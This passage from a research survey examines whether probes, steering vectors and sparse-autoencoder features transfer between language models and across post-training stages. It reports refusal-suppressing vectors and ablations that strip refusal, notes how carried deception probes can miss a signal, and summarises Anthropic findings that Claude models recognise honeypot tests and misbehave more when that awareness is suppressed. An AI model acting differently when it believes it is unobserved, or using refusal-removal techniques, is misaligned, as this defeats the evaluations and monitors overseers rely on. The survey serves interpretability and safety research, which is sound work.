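Congruity is 1 if both shares are 0.5, and 0.1 if both are 0.95. But it is also 1 if p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, because the two shares cancel out. A high score is therefore convincing only if both shares are near one half.

To test the measure, Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each of six known algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting-based algorithms, and 0.01 between sorting-based and counting-based networks. On IOI, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one of those families and 0.92 within the other. Earlier circuit studies had likewise found one algorithm in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one throughout Pythia.

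The practical gain is that researchers could check whether an old interpretation applies to a successor without first working out the successor's algorithm. For IOI, Sun and Toneva suggest that someone interested in Pythia-2.8B could study Pythia-160M instead. They also prove how differences in representation limit agreement in interpretation:

ε ≥ (d − slack) / (L + 1)

Here ε bounds the distance between the interpretations, and d is the distance between the models' representations. The slack covers differences in the models' outputs and errors in summarising their layers, and L is the largest factor by which a small change in the circuit can be magnified in the representation. A large enough d therefore means that the interpretations differ. The reverse inference is safe only if the interpretation is detailed. A description such as "outputs the right name" fits every model that solves IOI,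 however it does so, so Schiffman's finding of shared cores and Xu's finding of differing heads could both be accurate, at different levels of detail.

The method still requires some circuit discovery, because researchers must know which components they can alter harmlessly. Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier studies of GPT-2 and Pythia. The low score between the families could also have another explanation, since their activations might differ for reasons unrelated to the IOI algorithm, such as training data. Testing both families on a task they are known to solve the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

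## Translating features and probes from one model to another

A developer who replaces a model may have a probe that detects some property in the old one, or a steering vector that changes some behaviour. Even if the two models share an algorithm, these tools will not work unchanged on the new model, because each is a list of numbers in the old model's coordinates. The developer has to translate them or collect labelled examples and start again.

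### Why copying fails

If the new model's activations have more dimensions, a direction from the old model has too few entries to use there. Copying can also fail when the sizes match. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the probes scored at chance.

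Features and probes need translating between models because the orientation of the residual stream is arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow explain that rotations matter most because transformers rescale each activation vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Adjusting the weights can then preserve the model's output only if the stream is rotated, reflected or scaled uniformly. If every layer read the stream linearly, the weights could also compensate for stretching some axes. The rescaling therefore limits how one model's coordinates can vary, but two separately trained models may still differ by more than a rotation.

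*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* tested how well one model's activations work in another after a rotation. The researchers pasted activations from an English model into a German one, trying to make it name the capital from a different fact. The German model's own activations did this in 98% of cases, rotated English activations in 85%, and random noise in about 50%. Unrotated English activations sometimes had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that these still carry a coherent signal, but that it points the wrong way in the German model's coordinates.

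### Fitting an affine map

A more flexible approach is to run both models on the same texts, record their activations, and fit a formula that predicts one from the other:

h(new) ≈ A h(old) + p

Here A is a matrix and p is a constant shift. Researchers usually choose them by ridge regression, which needs no labels for the texts and minimises the squared error while penalising large entries in A.

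Suppose both models' activations have only two dimensions, and the map sends (a, b) to (b + 10, 2a). The old model's average activations are (4, 1) on refused requests and (1, 1) on accepted ones, so its steering vector for refusal is the difference, (3, 0). The map sends the two averages to (11, 8) and (11, 2), which differ by (0, 6). Applying only the linear part of the map, (a, b) → (b, 2a), to the steering vector also gives (0, 6), because the 10 is added to both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Applying the whole map to the steering vector would give (10, 6), which points mostly along the first axis, where the new model's averages for refused and accepted requests don't differ.

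A probe has to be translated differently, because it takes the old model's activations as input. We convert each new activation (c, d) back to (d/2, c − 10) and then apply the probe. If the probe's score was a + b, it becomes d/2 + c − 10, so its direction changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). A steering vector of (1, 1) would instead become (1, 2). Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give the general rule in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*: we multiply a steering vector by the forward map's matrix, and a probe by the transpose of the reverse map's matrix. These two matrices are the same if the map is a pure rotation.

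*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) offered a reason to expect such maps to exist. It proposed that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer use features from one universal set, and that each model's activations are a projection of this set into a smaller space. If the same features are active with the same strength in two models, an affine map connects their activations.

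To test this, they fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 128 ordinary requests and 128 harmful ones to compute a vector that suppresses refusal, carried it to the other model, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses to harmful prompts. The carried vector had about the same effect as one computed in the target model, both from 2B to 9B and from 9B to 2B. The test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. Their formula for the carried vector also includes the shift p, which should cancel. Steering worked anyway, possibly because the shift was small compared with the mapped vectors.

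Oozeer and colleagues, working independently in 2025, had less success with affine maps. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team reported mixed or negative results for these maps and mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, fitted to the same data as the steering vectors. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* that the Oozeer team's vectors removed backdoors and controlled refusal in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

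Researchers can also test a map by model stitching, which means running the first layers of one model, translating the activations, and running the later layers of another model on the result. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and got a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The medium model's later layers could evidently use the translated activations, but they could not make up for what the small model had failed to compute. Stitching Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36), so a map can lose information even within a family.

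Chen and colleagues also translated whole sparse autoencoders. They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applied the smaller model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back. The translated autoencoder performed worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can describe only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. However, using it as a starting point for further training saved 30% to 50% of the computation.

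Some features transferred better than others. To separate features tied to structure from those tied to content, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. Features that were active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred. Features tied to content transferred either well or hardly at all. Steering vectors for the language of a response also had mixed results between the two Gemma models. They worked for some languages and failed for others, and tended to work better for more common ones.

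### The text used to fit the map

A vector carried over from one model can change another model's behaviour without keeping its meaning, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change something. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) therefore compared carried directions for misaligned behaviour with random and perpendicular directions of the same length. According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary of the results, these controls changed behaviour about as much as the carried directions did.

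Armstrong and colleagues ran a much larger test with the same kind of controls, on 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They carried three tools between all 110 ordered pairs, except where the target's own tool did not work: a refusal direction, a direction that scores whether an answer is correct, and a sentiment probe. For the first two, they calculated how much of the effect survived:

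recovery = (effect of carried tool − baseline) / (effect of target's own tool − baseline)

The result depended heavily on the text used to build the map. The table shows recovery for refusal and two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA. For the sentiment probe, it shows accuracy, which was 89.5% for the target model's own probe.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
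|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data used to fit the map was enough to raise recovery to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size and family made little difference once such prompts were included. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered a 70-billion-parameter one with 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction.

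The explanation is that regression can only learn where a direction goes if the activations vary along it. If none of the training texts are harmful requests, the activations may hardly vary along the refusal direction, and the ridge penalty shrinks its image towards zero. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score c between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the tool survives this shrinkage. They prove that if the two models are linearly related on the relevant prompts, then

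sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where θ is the angle between the expected carried direction and the target's own, and κ is a number of at least 1 that depends on the pair of models. For refusal, the average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the extra prompts. Even in the best case, κ = 1, the first figure allows an error of about 28 degrees, while the second allows only about 6.

Coverage also explains the low figure for ARC. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers. The correctness direction is applied to activations from a question followed by an answer, so the map was fitted on the wrong kind of activation.

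How much work a translation saves depends on the tool. Translating a refusal direction saves none, because a new direction computed in the target model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97% of the full effect. The transfer is still evidence that the two models implement refusal in corresponding ways. Translating a correctness direction does save work, because computing a new one requires labels showing which answers are right. On ARC, the translated direction was as useful as about 25 labelled questions from the target model.

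Probes may survive translation better than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker translated both between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their AUC above chance, while the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. This fits the argument by Joshi and colleagues that steering needs a closer match between representations than classification does. But the maps predicted activations less accurately on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text, so some of the loss may have occurred because the neutral text covered these topics poorly. AUC also compresses differences near its maximum, and on a scale that corrects for this, the probes did better in only 9 of the 12 comparisons.

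### Distances to shared examples

Another approach needs no map. If two models arrange inputs similarly, we can describe each input by its distances to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and train the probe on those distances. Bakker and Louizos used the angle between activation vectors:

s(u, v) = arccos[u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)]

With anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description of an input x is the list

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(aₖ))]

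The list has k entries regardless of the model's width, and its third entry always refers to the third example. As with CKA, rotating the activations does not change these angles, but stretching or shifting them would, so this method is less flexible than an affine map. To avoid matching layers, Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles.

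They trained a linear probe on one model's lists and applied it unchanged to another's. The new model only had to process the 300 or 600 anchors, which needed no labels. When several older models were available, they chose the probe that transferred best among those models. The table compares these transferred probes with probes of the same design trained on the target model itself, averaging over datasets where there were several.

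| What the probe predicts | AUC when trained on the target | AUC when carried | AUC above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose | 0.995 to 1.000 | 0.983 to 0.999 | 99.1% |
| Which option is correct | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's output is unsafe | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether a maths solution will turn out right | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

The maths result is the most impressive, because the probe reads only the first 128 tokens of a solution and the transferred probe did as well as one trained on the target model. The safety AUC is less reassuring because it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor in use has to keep false alarms low. Performance losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos allowed only 10% false positives.

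The method can work without an exact match between anchors. In one test, the researchers hid which anchor was which and tried to recover the pairing from the distances alone. They matched only 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, yet the probes kept more than 90% of their original AUC. The overall arrangement of the anchors apparently matters more than any single anchor.

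A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters also transferred to one with 70 billion. It predicted the correct option on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from the larger model's activations with an AUC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer in the opposite direction gave near-chance performance.

The probe trained on the small model worked better on the large one than on the small one, where a probe of this kind reached only 0.682. This may be because the probe mostly reads which option the model is about to choose. The large model usually chooses correctly, so its choice is a better guide to the right answer than the small model's. Bakker and Louizos found that probes for the correct option transferred better to models that answered more questions correctly, which fits this explanation. If so, the result shows that the two models encode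 their choices alike, but not that they encode the truth alike.

### Crosscoders

Both methods start with a property that a researcher has already picked out. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, does not. It processes the same text with both models, computes one set of feature activations from the pair, and uses them to reconstruct each model's activations:

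loss = ‖x(A) − Σ fᵢ aᵢ‖² + ‖x(B) − Σ fᵢ bᵢ‖²

Here x(A) and x(B) are the activations of models A and B, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. Each feature has a direction aᵢ in model A and a direction bᵢ in model B, so the finished dictionary can also be used to translate features between the models.

Researchers usually look for differences between the models by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

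relative length = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A relative length of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a relative length of 1 means that only model A uses it. But the loss favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces both errors. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and found that even the 500 features most skewed towards Llama had an average relative length of only 0.89. Their directions in Qwen were still about an eighth as long as those in Llama.

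They therefore designed a variant that divides the dictionary in advance into features for A only, features for B only, and shared features. Apart from an auxiliary term, its loss is

loss = ‖x(A) − Σ(A-only, shared) fᵢ aᵢ‖² + ‖x(B) − Σ(B-only, shared) fᵢ bᵢ‖²

Training no longer rewards an A-only feature for helping to reconstruct B, so it doesn't push the feature towards being shared. However, the researcher has to decide how many features to reserve, and training may fill the reserved places even if the models have fewer real differences than that. On artificial data where the exclusive features were known, the variant found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

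Jiralerspong and Bricken trained this variant on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, reserving 5% of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. To translate a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, they found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the vector and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighting closer matches more heavily. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so the crosscoder had not learned sycophancy as a single feature. Adding the translated vector made Qwen flatter users much as Llama did. They support this with a comparison of sample responses but give no recovery rate like those for affine maps.

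Among the features reserved for one model, the researchers found one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about topics such as Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen's answers more truthful. A feature reserved for Llama controlled assertions of American superiority. The researchers also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had expected the political differences because of earlier work, but they had not known about this one.

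To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to transfer the feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The political and copyright features all scored 5, the maximum. This is useful evidence because the map does not depend on the crosscoder. But the findings of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a feature could also score high without being exclusive. If the text used to fit the map contained little about Chinese politics, the map might fail to transfer a direction that does have a counterpart in Llama.

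Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. Repeating the training also gave somewhat different results, as it does for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The broad feature for Communist Party alignment appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

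### When the property is present but the probe fails

Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that calling a feature exclusive to one model is a claim about how a concept is represented. Llama can encode the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party even if no single direction in its activations plays the same role as Qwen's feature. Similarly, a probe transferred from one model can fail on another that still encodes the property, because the probe is only one way to read that property from the activations.

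The clearest failure of transfer is on GPT-OSS-20B. Bakker and Louizos's probes for mathematical correctness, trained on other models, had an AUC of 0.524 to 0.531 on this model, barely above chance. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so its activations do indicate whether a solution will be right, but the probes from other models do not detect this. Probes for the correct option in trivia questions did transfer to GPT-OSS, with an average AUC of 0.944, so its coordinates are not incompatible with those of the other models in general. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths test, which may have contributed to the failure, but its training also differed from that of the other models.

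The same thing happened with Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe trained on this model predicted the correct option well, while probes from all five other models were near chance. Llama-3.2-3B also answered the fewest of these questions correctly. If probes from other models mostly detect which answer it chooses, they would fail here even though its activations contain other information about the truth.

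Carried probes were also near chance on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but at least partly for a different reason. A probe trained on that model scored only 0.682, so there was much less to read. Without this comparison, a developer could not tell whether a carried probe had missed a readable signal or there was little signal to read. This matters for a safety monitor because a low score from a carried deception probe might mean that the new model is not deceptive, that it no longer represents deception in a readable way, or that it represents deception along a direction the old probe misses.

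The comparison requires labelled examples from the new model, which translation was meant to make unnecessary. Measurements without labels can give a partial warning. In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, refusal directions with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the native effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But coverage depends only on the old model's activations, so it can show that a map lacks relevant data but not that the new model represents the property differently. A few labels may be enough to check for that. With ten labelled TruthfulQA questions, the researchers built a direction in the new model that recovered 96% of the full effect, although ten labelled ARC questions gave only 70%.

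## What further training keeps and changes inside a model

Developers make many successors by taking the finished weights of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and training them further. Tools built for the base model can be used on these successors without translation, but whether they still identify the same things depends on how much the training changes the model.

### How much the weights change

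Developers mainly use four procedures for further training. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce example answers. Distillation is often the same procedure with a stronger model's answers as the examples. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

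In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. They attribute the difference mainly to the training text, because a model needs little adjustment to learn from answers it might have produced itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers also changed few weights.

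They treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This test can miss large relative changes in small weights, since a weight that doubled from 0.00001 to 0.00002 would count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore made the tolerance proportional to the weight. They counted a weight as unchanged if

|w(new) − w(old)| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w(new)|, |w(old)|)

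By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The table gives some of the results.

| Starting model | Further-trained model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on maths | 53.8% |
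| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL v2 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | UniReason SFT | Supervised fine-tuning on maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | UniReason RL | Reinforcement learning on maths | 68.3% |

These shares are not fixed properties of a method. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changed share grows as reinforcement learning continues.

Some weights also appear unchanged only because of how they are stored. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format so coarse that the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If training moves a weight from 1 to 1.003, the stored value is still 1. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that more changes were large enough to register, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Mukherjee and colleagues found that nearly all weight matrices changed to a similar degree, apart from the parameters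 that rescale activations, so researchers can't assume that reinforcement learning has left any particular layer unchanged.

Most findings are about activations, so activations are a more direct measure. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) gave the same prompts to base models and their successors. After distillation, the cosine similarity between a prompt's old and new activations was 0.79 to 0.96. For the reinforcement learning checkpoints in a preliminary run, it was at least 0.9998. Distillation and instruction tuning also rotated the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts by 17° to 35°, although probes fitted to the base models still worked on the successors. After distillation, directions for properties unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

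### Whether a feature dictionary survives

A sparse autoencoder is expensive to train, so researchers would like to reuse a base model's dictionary on the chat model that developers make from it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tried this with Mistral-7B. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

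recovery = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the dictionary) / (loss with the layer zeroed − normal loss)

The base model's dictionary recovered 98.85% of the loss, and one trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. High scores are easy to get on this measure because zeroing the layer raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, and almost any sensible reconstruction does much better than that. The dictionaries differed more in how much of the variance in the chat model's activations they explained, with 60.9% for the base model's dictionary and 69.2% for the chat model's own.

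Kissane and colleagues had also left out activations with unusually large values, which the base dictionary reconstructed very badly. These made up under 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, making the dictionary about as good as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million.

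On the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's dictionary did not transfer to the chat model. Kissane and colleagues think this is because the two models' weights differed unusually much. Some chat models differ from their base much more than others, so a researcher should check how much the weights differ before reusing a dictionary.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Base dictionaries reconstructed chat models' activations on conversations 7% to 8% worse than base models' activations on ordinary text. About 5 points of this loss came from switching to conversations and only 2 to 3 from switching to the chat model, so most of it would have occurred with the base model too. The Qwen2.5 pairs lost very little, possibly because their base models had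 already seen many conversations in training.

A dictionary can keep working even when its features become active on different tokens. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same text and selected the tokens where their activations differed substantially, about 13% to 17% of the total. At these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either version were active in both. They call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts. Because of how they selected the tokens, the figures overstate the change on typical text.

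Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B shows why the drift matters. They used the base model's dictionary to find the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, then combined them to approximate its refusal direction. When they removed the combined direction, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they instead chose the 64 features that responded most in the base model, removing the combination left about 70% of responses safe. Only five features were on both lists. The base model's dictionary therefore contained features that could control refusal in the chat model, but someone who had studied only the base model would have picked mostly the wrong ones.

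Fine-tuning may still have created new features. The combination of chat features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounted for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest might come from other entries in the dictionary or from features that the base model lacked. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to look for both concepts that shift and concepts that emerge during fine-tuning.

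### A direction that outlasts later training

Developers usually apply several stages of post-training, and some change a model's representations much more than others. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in public checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They averaged the differences in activations across 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

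The directions from the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and from the reasoning version, called Think, were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger (angles of about 44° and 34°). The direction also separated real conversations from test questions better after supervised fine-tuning, and this improvement then levelled off. These results fit the weight measurements, in which supervised fine-tuning changes the weights far more than preference training does.

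The direction's effects kept changing after its orientation had settled. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side made the models more likely to mention being tested. This effect grew with each training stage and became concentrated in fewer layers. A researcher could reuse the direction from the fine-tuned checkpoint on the Think version but would have to choose the layer and steering strength again.

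What the direction represents is less certain. Heidari and colleagues tested six models, including four from outside the Olmo family. Across them, a prompt's position along this direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 in every layer. The real conversations and test questions used in the comparison also differ in style and subject, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

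### Refusal depends on how the model learned it

The Olmo checkpoints come from successive stages of post-training. A developer can also go back to the base model and train it by another method, which gives less reason to expect agreement. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training.

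In all three families, each training method produced a different refusal direction, and none matched the base model's. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but after reasoning-based training it strengthened only gradually through the network.

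Nguyen and colleagues then patched activations to find the components that affected refusal. In Llama, a single attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning. After reasoning-based training, the MLP block in layer 31 had the largest effect, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks. The head worked against refusal in all three versions, but its measured effect was −0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning, −0.20 after reasoning-based training and −0.15 after ORPO. The finding that this head works against refusal would therefore carry over from one version to another, but the size of its effect would not. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested.

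Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 prompts for ORPO and 20,000 for the other two methods, because preference training needs pairs of answers. The data may therefore explain some of the difference between ORPO and the other methods. The evidence that reasoning-based training produces a distinct mechanism is stronger, because it and ordinary fine-tuning used matched data.

### Old and new mechanisms in reasoning models

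Developers also use further training to make models that reason at length before answering. If this training mostly reuses what the base model could already do, findings about the base model should remain useful.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They found a direction in the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B and added it to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into the same base. This made the reasoning model backtrack, but adding the direction to the base model did not. The base model already had the representation, and training seems to have built a new circuit that responds to it. Ward and colleagues think this direction is one of several involved.

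*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* approaches the question by trying to rebuild the reasoning model from its base. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector to make the base model take that step. They then let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two preferred different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step and added the matching vector to the base model. They measured success as

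gap recovered = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

On maths problems, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This fits the weight measurements. It also fits Ward and colleagues' result, because if a distilled model's circuits respond to an old direction in a new way, steering the base model along that direction won't reproduce the behaviour.

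The base model does not account for all of the 76%, because the reasoning model determines where to steer and which vector to use. The 11% is also weak evidence of new mechanisms, since it shows only that this particular reconstruction failed. The method recovered almost nothing for the two smallest distilled models but 15% to 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so model size also affects the result. All four reinforcement learning models came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four distilled models came from DeepSeek, so other differences between the projects may have contributed. The reinforcement learning models still did better in comparisons at the same size.

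### Snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

None of these comparisons can be made with the finished model alone. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out that an analysis of one checkpoint can't show whether a feature came from the latest training or was already there. They also call for controls that separate the change of interest from general drift. Usually only the developer of a commercial model has its earlier checkpoints.

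Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* compares how active the features of a sparse autoencoder were in an early post-training snapshot and in the final model. The tests used several sets of prompts, including "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The ten features whose activation rose most on these tests included several related to fake or fictional content. The feature that rose most on the honeypots responded to fake or suspicious content. Feature activations barely changed on ordinary documents, which suggests that the rise was not just general drift.

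Anthropic then tested whether such features affect behaviour. On 100 honeypot prompts, Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers suppressed 14 vectors one at a time, ten from the autoencoder and four from contrasting prompts. Suppressing each vector reduced mentions of testing, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8% or 9% at most. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without any steering. Recognising tests therefore probably explains only part of why Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, though Nanda attributes its good behaviour to that recognition.

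To compare Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 directly, Anthropic used a method that needs no shared coordinates:

amplified logits = new logits + α · (new logits − old logits)

When α is above zero, the output exaggerates how the new model differs from the old one. With its differences exaggerated, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing more often, and sometimes earlier in its response. This method can reveal a change that is rare in normal use, but it cannot show where the change is inside the model.

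### What Anthropic tested again

In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, using the general method of earlier system cards such as the one for Opus 4.6. Suppressing evaluation awareness again reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Anthropic describes the overall result as in line with those for previous models.

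The experiment re-tested the effect but not the features found in Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers built new vectors from the new model's own activations, as with the emotion vectors. The three vectors were for awareness of being in a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview and give no corresponding result for the version Anthropic released. The size of the effect can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's because the vectors and scenarios changed along with the model.

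Anthropic's statements about later models are consistent with the general finding. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Mythos 5, it reports significant evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words, and introduces more detailed ways to measure it. Neither statement is a re-test of the features from Sonnet 4.5. Different measurements of evaluation awareness are also not interchangeable. In Mythos Preview, a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with judgements based on verbal summaries of the activations.

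Another result from Mythos Preview casts some doubt on Anthropic's explanation of the change in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had argued that the feature for fake or suspicious content restrains misbehaviour and became more active during training, so its rise probably explains part of the improvement. But when Anthropic tried to explain changes in Mythos Preview's behaviour in a similar way, it found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A feature that restrains misbehaviour in a finished model may therefore have had a weaker or different effect in the early snapshot. Researchers would have to steer the feature in both versions to find out, because comparing how active it is would not reveal a change in its effect.

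## Whether a probe built for one version works on the next

If findings go out of date when developers update a model, the consequences are most immediate for probes, because developers use them to monitor live systems. Researchers can also test this objection easily by training a probe on one version, freezing it, and measuring how well it works on the next.

### Why developers monitor models with probes

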